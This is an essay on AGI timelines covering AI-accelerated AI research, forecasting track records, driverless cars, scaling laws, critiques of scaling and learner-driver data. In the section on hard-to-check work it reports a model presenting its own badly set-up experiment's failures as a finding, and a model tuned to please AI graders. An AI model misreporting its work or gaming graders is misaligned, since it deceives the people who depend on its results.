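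There is also evidence that models with equal scores can differ in usefulness. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

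### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI makes AI researchers faster, better models will arrive sooner, and these will make the researchers faster still. Straight-line extrapolation leaves out this feedback loop. Forecasts that include it give the earliest dates, and those dates depend on how strong the effect already is.

The best evidence comes from the METR investigation at Anthropic that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current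 acceleration.

Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger change in how fast people work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The argument has three steps:

1. AI improves because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must contribute three times as much as before to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If methods normally contribute two thirds, they must contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.
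2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the pace is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. Doubling or tripling the pace with the same computing power then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of what Anthropic needs today is a factor of ten.

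Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. That is surprisingly close, although people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They then forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending staff's estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November, the median was February 2027. Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so the closeness of the results is weaker support than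 it looks.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

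These numbers allow a rough check on METR's. If agents succeed at slightly under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably about two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Still, the success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast progress.

The assumption behind the early dates is that nothing else will hold research back as AI takes over more of it. If AI did half of all research work instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half at their old speed. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, similarly says that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably lag behind the figures for code and experiments. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

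Judgement may be one such bottleneck. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November tests, which included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and no computer can check whether a research direction was a good choice.

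Another objection is that the forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on an estimate that outsiders cannot check, namely that AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Controlled experiments would help, and METR has begun to run them. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

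### Eighteen months of forecasts about AI

Todd, who had written in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, checked in October 2026 how forecasts from the previous 18 months had turned out. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
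|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
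| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Most other forecasters were less optimistic than Todd about the two benchmarks, so their errors were larger. The mathematics forecast was wrong by 28 years. Even Todd had given the predicted event only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Progress was also a little slower than the scenario "AI 2027" predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent.

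Todd gives two reasons why he forecast slower progress than actually occurred. Progress had sped up in 2024, and it wasn't clear in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. A model that improves from 2 to 4 percent on a hard benchmark has doubled its score, and the same proportional improvement would take it from 10 to 20 percent, not to 12.

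Others also underestimated progress after they knew about the faster trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the best 50 percent time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, and METR's November figure of about a work week is at the upper end of that forecast.

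Forecasters did not always underestimate the pace of change. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it did not come close. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

The verdict also depends on which predictions are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions. Five had come due by August 2026, and four of those had failed. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90 percent of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was about a test, a gold-medal score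 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the failures were mostly about AI doing people's jobs. Five predictions are a tiny sample, however, and the site selects for prominence.

### Promises about driverless cars

The record on driving looks quite different. In September 2012, Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Eight years later, in October 2020, Google's driverless car project, now called Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix.

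Other companies did worse. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. Argo AI, which was developing the technology for Ford, closed in 2022. General Motors planned a 2019 launch for a robotaxi service run by its subsidiary Cruise, postponed it, and stopped funding the project in December 2024. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's robotaxi service opened in June 2025 with a small number of cars in Austin, each with an employee in the passenger seat.

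AI researchers were more cautious. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by 2027, which is still a year away. That forecast doesn't look absurd, since Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025, although it put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks at the truck manufacturer's request.

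### Why forecasts ran slow on benchmarks and fast on driving

Part of the answer is that most of the people in Todd's comparison had nothing to sell, while the promises about cars came from companies that needed investors, engineers and permission to use public roads. AI company leaders, the group Todd found too optimistic, are in a similar position to those companies.

But incentives can't explain why the outsiders were too slow. It probably matters more that a driverless taxi has to be much more reliable than a model that does well on a benchmark. A model that solves 94 percent of the problems on FrontierMath has nearly finished the benchmark, but a taxi that crashes on 6 percent of its trips is too dangerous to operate. An impressive demonstration can therefore come many years before a product, because the remaining work is on rare situations, and each further reduction in the failure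 rate takes a great deal of testing.

Digital tasks are also much easier to practise. A model can try a programming problem thousands of times in parallel, and a computer can mark every attempt at once. A car on a real road gets one attempt at a time, and some of its mistakes injure people. Simulation helps, but engineers still have to check that what works in simulation also works on real roads.

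Finally, the two sets of forecasts were about different kinds of event. A benchmark score depends only on the model, while a taxi service also needs permits, insurance, vehicles, maintenance and willing passengers. Several of the failed predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger were also about doing a job, including those on radiology and programming, which happen largely on a screen. The important difference therefore seems to be between passing a test and doing a job dependably, more than between digital and physical work.

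Metaculus' question defines AGI by something closer to a list of tests, and Todd's results suggest that AI could pass them earlier than most people expect. The LEAP definition is closer to doing jobs dependably, and there the history of driverless cars is a reason to allow for long delays between the first convincing demonstration and the finished product.

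## Would scaling current methods be enough?

Much of the progress in AI since 2019 has come from scaling, which means improving models with more computing power, data and parameters while using broadly the same methods. Extrapolating from this progress works only while its causes continue. Researchers disagree about how long developers can keep scaling and whether continued scaling would lead to AGI.

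### Where the extra computing power goes

Developers first scaled pretraining, by building larger networks and training them on more text and images. Since late 2024 they have also scaled up reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely.

Developers can also use more computing power when running a finished model. The model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6 percent for the new model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. Developers pay to train a model once, but every task it performs adds a computing cost, so spending more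 on training can be worthwhile if it reduces the time per task.

### The scaling law for pretraining

Researchers measure pretraining by its "loss", which is low when the model gives the true next token a high probability. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a formula for it, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, averaged over all the tokens in a test text.
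- N is the number of parameters in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies it with the entropy of natural text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many smaller training runs. A and α describe how much a larger network helps, and B and β how much more data helps.

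*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) estimates A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, E = 1.8172, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. From these numbers, we can calculate how many operations each successive 0.2 reduction in loss requires if we start with a small model of a billion parameters and increase N and D in equal proportion at each step.

| Loss | Parameters | Tokens | Computing power, compared with the row above |
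|---|---|---|---|
| 2.53 | 1 billion | 20 billion | – |
| 2.33 | 2.5 billion | 50 billion | 6 times as much |
| 2.13 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 16 times as much |
| 1.93 | 180 billion | 3.6 trillion | About 320 times as much |
| 1.73 | Impossible | Impossible | – |

Each step takes more compute than the last because N and D appear as powers with small exponents. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten shrinks the term A/N^α by only about 55 percent, and each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less because the term is already smaller. The last step is impossible because a loss of 1.73 is below E. The first model typically gives the true next token a probability of about 8 percent and the fourth about 15 percent, while a perfect model would give it about 16 percent.

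The formula is only approximate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that it fit the data relatively poorly, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions became much less accurate the further the predicted run was from the runs used to fit it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several alternative formulas. The fourth row of the table therefore illustrates how costs grow, but it is too imprecise for planning a training run.

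A more important limitation is that the law predicts only the average loss, not which abilities a model will have. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 0.001 to nearly 1, the model has gained a valuable skill, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0007. A model can therefore gain a lot of ability while its loss barely falls, and a falling loss doesn't guarantee any particular gain.

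Scaling laws show that each reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AGI will come from systems of models that use tools and work together, cites this as evidence of a bottleneck. But the laws don't measure how useful a small reduction in loss is. They also cover only pretraining, and much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

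### Chips, text and electricity

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Four more years at that rate would make the quarterly additions about 40 times as large by the end of 2030. If the largest training runs grew by the same factor, the formula implies that the last model in the table would improve from 1.93 to about 1.87.

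Epoch AI published its fullest study of the limits to scaling in August 2024. It estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030, and that developers would probably be limited first by electricity. Capacity has continued to grow, which fits that estimate so far.

Growth at this rate is unlikely to last until 2036. Ten years of it would multiply the computing power added each year by about 10,000. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres, so this would cost more than the world economy produces unless computing power became at least tens of times cheaper. If scaling alone can produce AGI, its best chance is therefore in the next several years, before growth has to slow.

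Text is running out sooner. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. But more text would lower average loss only slightly. Under the estimates above, an infinitely large network trained on 10 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.853, and training it on all 300 trillion would lower that by only about 0.026. This small gain is one reason developers have turned to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own practice material.

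*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a much gloomier estimate about reinforcement learning by the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimates that scaling reinforcement learning for language models by the same factor as developers already had would take a million data centres and five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year. According to a footnote in the essay, doing it a second time would take a trillion data centres, so each step is a millionfold increase. Ord's estimate is a good reason to think that nobody will scale reinforcement learning a millionfold by 2032. It doesn't rule out a hundredfold increase, or more efficient methods that need less scaling.

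### The case that scaling is enough

In a 2022 passage that *Position* quotes, researchers at DeepMind said they expected that scaling data, computing power and parameters would produce an agent that could do a large number of tasks and learn others with little extra data. A year later, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

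The strongest support for this view is that one training method has produced skill in law, programming and mathematics, without a separate system for each. Developers trained a network to predict text, let it practise on problems that a computer could mark, and did both on a larger scale each year. In METR's November measurement, the best model trained this way could finish software tasks that take a person about a week.

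The mathematical results of 2026 are even harder to dismiss. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and has helped solve long-open problems. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes an AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use for the forces inside the atom. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. There is also a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and physicists appointed by OpenAI confirmed that this version states the intended result.

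Anthropic's model took 30 hours to formalise an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer could check it, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started the same job in 2024 and expected it to take years. This shows that a model can work accurately through a very long task, while the new proofs show that models can find ideas that nobody had written down.

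It is less clear how much of this is due to scaling. The newsletter Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which suggests that data passes through some of its layers more than once. That would be a change in design as well as in size. People now count reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as a "current" method, but it was new two years ago. The claim that scaling got AI this far is therefore true only if "scaling" includes a steady supply of moderate inventions.

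Even OpenAI's leaders disagree about what to call the result. Latent Space reports that at the launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the model as an automated research intern.

### No lasting learning after deployment

A trained model normally loses what it learned in a session when the session ends. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, which covers a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), lists this lack of continual learning among the main shortcomings of current systems. It also lists the lack of episodic memory, or memory of particular events.

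This matters most in jobs. A new employee is often not very useful in the first week, but becomes useful by learning how the firm works, what the boss dislikes and which ideas have already failed. A model that has to relearn all this every day is at a serious disadvantage, even if it is cleverer than the employee.

People usually answer that developers can work around the problem. A model can keep notes and read them at the start of each session, and its developer can record its mistakes and use them to train the next version. Leading companies now release new versions every few months or even weeks, so their models do learn from use, though slowly and with all copies updated together.

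Neither solution fully matches learning on the job. Notes work well for facts and instructions but poorly for skills that are hard to put into words, such as riding a bicycle. Updating the weights for each customer runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task damages its performance on old ones. Still, developers have several partial solutions and strong commercial reasons to improve them. The objection is a good reason to doubt that today's models can replace employees, but a weaker reason to think the problem will last ten years.

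### Poor sample efficiency

Even a model that never stopped learning might learn too slowly to be useful. This is the forum essay's main argument, and its example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first learned to imitate many human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay compares this with a hypothetical professional who plays 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of practice. By this comparison, the human learns more than 2,500 times as fast.

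That figure is a fair measure of AlphaStar but weak evidence about pretrained models. AlphaStar started with no knowledge outside StarCraft, whereas the professional had learned to see, plan and read before starting to play. A better test is to give a pretrained model a game it has had little chance to study.

Epoch AI did something close to this with Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of its runs at the hardest difficulty. It won 17 percent on the original game, which is nearly ten years old and which people have discussed at length online, though the original's hardest difficulty is harder than the sequel's. So prior knowledge of the particular game can't fully explain the model's wins, and the model didn't need thousands of years of practice. But the best human players win about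 95 percent of runs in the sequel and 85 percent in the original.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from François Chollet's ARC Prize, gives a model small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by playing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. According to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, the model used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison did not. The ARC Prize team called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that it did not prove general intelligence.

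Sceptics can reply that the slow learning has only moved to an earlier stage. Yann LeCun has estimated that a person reading eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to get through the text used to train the models of early 2024. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, needing that much text counts against the model. But a developer has to train a model only once and can then copy it millions of times, which matters for what AI will be able to do. Slow learning is a much more serious problem for skills that come up after training, or that leave few records, than for skills that millions of people have written about.

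The essay gives good examples of skills with few records. Therapists rarely record their sessions because of privacy, important negotiations happen in private, and there may be no videos of someone using an obscure factory tool. If a model needs thousands of times as many examples as a person, there aren't enough examples of these skills to train it. Whether it needs that many depends on how much it can carry over from other things it has learned, and the results on new games suggest it can carry over a fair amount.

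### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun accepts that language models are useful but thinks they are the wrong starting point for human-level AI. One of his arguments is that text leaves out most of what people learn by watching, because writers assume that readers already know it. To support this, he estimated in the 2024 podcast interview that a large language model is trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much. His figure for the child assumes about 16,000 waking hours at 20 megabytes a second.

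Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, since most of what an eye takes in barely changes from one second to the next. People who are blind from birth also develop normal intelligence with far less visual data. LeCun replies that the repetition in visual data is useful, because a learner can only discover patterns in data that has them.

His other argument is that errors build up. A language model produces one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)^n chance of being correct. At about 700 tokens a page, the 1,147-page proof would take about 800,000 tokens. Even if e were only one in 100,000, the chance of a correct proof would be about 0.03 percent.

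Since the proof exists, at least one assumption behind the formula must be wrong, most likely that a model can't recover from a mistake. Current models often notice and fix mistakes in their reasoning, and they can use Lean to check every step. LeCun's argument is stronger when a model gets no feedback about its mistakes.

The alternative that LeCun proposes has two main parts. The first is a world model that learns from video by a method he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works roughly as follows:

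1. One network, the encoder, turns the present scene into an abstract summary, which is a list of numbers much shorter than the image.
2. The encoder, or a near copy of it, does the same for a later or hidden part of the video.
3. A second network, the predictor, tries to work out the second summary from the first. If the system is going to act, the predictor also receives the action taken in between.
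4. Training reduces the difference between the predicted summary and the real one, with a safeguard that stops the encoder from giving every scene the same summary.

The system never has to predict individual pixels. LeCun considers this essential because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, and a network trained to predict such details wastes most of its resources. The second part is planning, in which the system searches for a sequence of actions that should achieve a given goal according to its world model, then carries out the first action.

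Some evidence suggests that this works. In 2025, Meta trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no data from. The tasks were simple, however, and no JEPA system has come close to language models in mathematics or programming.

In its chapter on AI with a physical body, AAAI (2025) argues that a system which only observes the world, through text or video, learns what tends to go together but can't learn how to act. To learn that, it needs to try things and see what happens. If this is right, neither more text nor more video will be enough, which may be why V-JEPA 2 needed the robot recordings. But the chapter finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building machines that act in the world as well as people do.

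Supporters of scaling can also point out that their methods aren't limited to text. Vision-language models already train on images, and reinforcement learning trains them on the results of their own actions, though mostly actions taken on computers. If the models still need experience of the physical world, developers might be able to add it with the same methods. Driving is a good test of how much of that experience they already have.

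Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues object more generally to building one model for everything. They argue that a specialised system will beat one that spreads its resources, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including countless random ones that never come up. Real problems have a lot in common, and general-purpose models have replaced many specialised ones in language and programming.

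### Weak performance where success is hard to check

Conventional software can check a model's proofs and programs, but not its research plans or chart designs. For those, developers have to rely on people, who are slow and expensive, or on another model, which may judge them poorly. Either way, the model being trained learns to produce work that the grader rates highly.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

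Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work are probably the best evidence on this point. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help. Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its staff, and a score of 100 percent meant Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

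*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

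In the November round, Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra had in October. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. But Hong found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings in their own results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which counts against using models as graders.

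The same company's models can therefore contribute to proofs that mathematicians had been unable to find, yet fail to notice that an experiment was set up badly. Performance is also uneven between fields where work is easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it held the record on Epoch's mathematics index but was behind Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index. Because of this unevenness, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer.

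The best reply is that models are improving at this sort of work too. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points from one version to the next. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier test, from February 2026, in which models failed every task that researcher Anson Ho gave them from his own work. Ho gave AI a 5 percent chance of being able to write a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by late 2028 or early 2029.

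Paid freelance work shows a similar trend. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of acceptable projects has risen from 2.5 percent for the best agent at the index's launch to 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Part of the increase came from better software around the models. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score would not mean AI could do a freelancer's whole job, because the projects come with clear instructions and need little outside context.

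So models are getting better at work that is hard to check, though they started from a much lower level than in mathematics. This may be the most serious of the four objections, since running a company, treating patients and choosing research directions all depend on judgements that nobody can check quickly.

### What AI researchers said about scaling in the AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey that accompanied the AAAI report, in which 76 percent of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The respondents know the field, but the figure needs some context.

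Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered the questions on AI with a physical body, so the 76 percent figure may also reflect the views of only some respondents.

The report's date matters more. Its panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and published in March 2025, when reasoning models were only months old and none of the mathematical results of 2026 existed. "Current approaches" meant the approaches of that time, so a respondent who doubted that larger versions of the 2024 models would be enough may have been right, even if today's methods turn out to be sufficient.

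In the same survey, nearly 62 percent of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. Models have since reached a very high level in mathematics while relying mostly on neural networks, although strict checking by Lean, a symbolic system, has been an important part of their success.

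### From slow learning to a chance below 0.1 percent

The forum essay draws a far stronger conclusion than the survey. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than one in 1,000, and a footnote puts the chance by the end of 2034 at less than one in 5,000. It argues that general intelligence requires fast learning, that AI learns thousands of times too slowly, and that scaling can't make up the difference.

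If all of this is true, scaling today's methods will not produce AGI. To put the chance at one in 1,000, one also has to be almost certain that nobody will find a better method in the seven years between the essay and the end of 2032. Spread evenly over those years, a one in 1,000 chance is about one in 7,000 each year.

The essay offers little support for such certainty. It names learning from video as one of the unsolved problems on the way to AGI, and says in a footnote that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved can't be nearly sure it won't be solved by 2032. There may be several such problems, and solving all of them in time is less likely than solving one, but that would justify a low probability rather than a tiny one.

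The argument itself may also be wrong. Someone who is 90 percent sure of it, and who would give AGI by 2032 a 5 percent chance if it were wrong, should put the overall chance at about 0.5 percent, which is five times the essay's upper limit.

One of the essay's claims has turned out to be wrong. In November 2025 it asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that they would even with a million times as much data and computing power. They did so in less than a year, with far less scaling. The lack of such ideas was the essay's main evidence that models can't generalise beyond their training data.

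The essay also cites, as support, surveys where the median date for AGI is after 2045. But a late median can still leave a substantial chance of AGI much earlier. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance by 2032 at about 25 percent, which is about 250 times the essay's figure.

The essay's arguments about data and adaptation are more convincing. Models still do poorly at work that few people have recorded, and their skills do not update as the world changes. These are good reasons to think AGI by 2032 is less likely than the heads of AI companies do.

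### Scaling could fail and AGI could still come within ten years

Even if scaling alone won't be enough, AGI could still arrive within ten years, because developers are also looking for new methods. They are doing so with more money and more researchers than ever before, and increasingly with help from AI. Many people in the debate overlook this and treat "scaling alone won't be enough" and "AGI is more than ten years away" as the same claim.

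The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore a sum of two parts:

P(AGI by 2036) = P(scaling is enough) × P(in time, if it is) + P(scaling is not enough) × P(new methods arrive in time, if it isn't)

Suppose, for illustration, that scaling has a 20 percent chance of being enough and, if it is, an 80 percent chance of producing AGI by 2036. If it isn't enough, suppose researchers have a 25 percent chance of finding and building what is missing by then. The overall chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 percent plus 20 percent, or 36 percent, and more than half of it comes from the case in which scaling isn't enough. Someone certain that scaling won't be enough would still put the chance at 25 percent.

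LeCun's position has this form, since he thinks language models are a dead end but runs a company to build the alternative. The 76 percent in the AAAI survey could also include people who expect AGI in 2032 and people who expect it in 2132. To argue that AGI is implausible within ten years, a sceptic has to show that the missing methods will take longer than that to find, and the timing of new ideas is very hard to predict.

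## How much does a person already know before the first driving lesson?

Yann LeCun's comparison of teenagers with machines depends on how much practice people need and how much they know before they start. Data on learner drivers show that most people need more than 20 hours of practice to get a licence, and far more to drive alone as safely as experienced drivers. Their prior knowledge is harder to measure because it comes from 16 or 17 years of doing other things.

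### Hours of practice before the test

Britain sets no minimum number of hours of practice for learner drivers. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers* (2026), a consultation on whether to set one, cites studies in which new drivers reported an average of 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and another 13 to 20 with family or friends. In *Driver2020*, a trial of safety measures for drivers aged 17 to 24, Helman and Weekley (2024) found averages of 70 to 74 hours in total.

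Most US states set a minimum number of supervised driving hours for young learners. According to *GDL Supervised Hours*, a page from the US road safety agency NHTSA, 47 states and the District of Columbia had a minimum in November 2021, and about half of them required 50 hours. *Strong graduated licensing laws maximize benefits*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reports that Texas has raised its minimum from 20 hours to 30 and Maine from 35 to 70. Some Australian states require much more, according to *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on new drivers by Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016).

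| Place | Hours | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 30 | Legal minimum |
| About half of the US states with a minimum | 50 | Legal minimum |
| Maine | 70 | Legal minimum |
| Britain | 70–74 | Average that new drivers reported |
| Queensland | 100 | Legal minimum |
| Victoria | 120 | Legal minimum |

The legal minimums are a rough guide to what learners do. In interviews in five US states, only 32 percent of parents knew how many hours their child had to complete.

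Many learners also fail the test. The Independent's *UK's driving test pass rate soars to five-year high* (2026) gives a British pass rate of 51.4 percent for May 2026. Figures that the transport minister Simon Lightwood gave Parliament in *Driving Tests* (2026) show that 51 percent of the roughly 1.84 million tests in the year to March 2025 were second or later attempts. For many people, the 70 hours therefore include practice after a failed test.

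### What a learner can do after 20 hours

Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that most beginners learn to steer, control their speed, stay in lane, turn and reverse in about six hours, although few studies have measured this. Learning to merge, judge what other drivers intend and notice hazards takes much longer, though nobody knows exactly how long. After 20 hours, a typical learner can probably handle the car well and cope with ordinary traffic with an experienced driver in the next seat.

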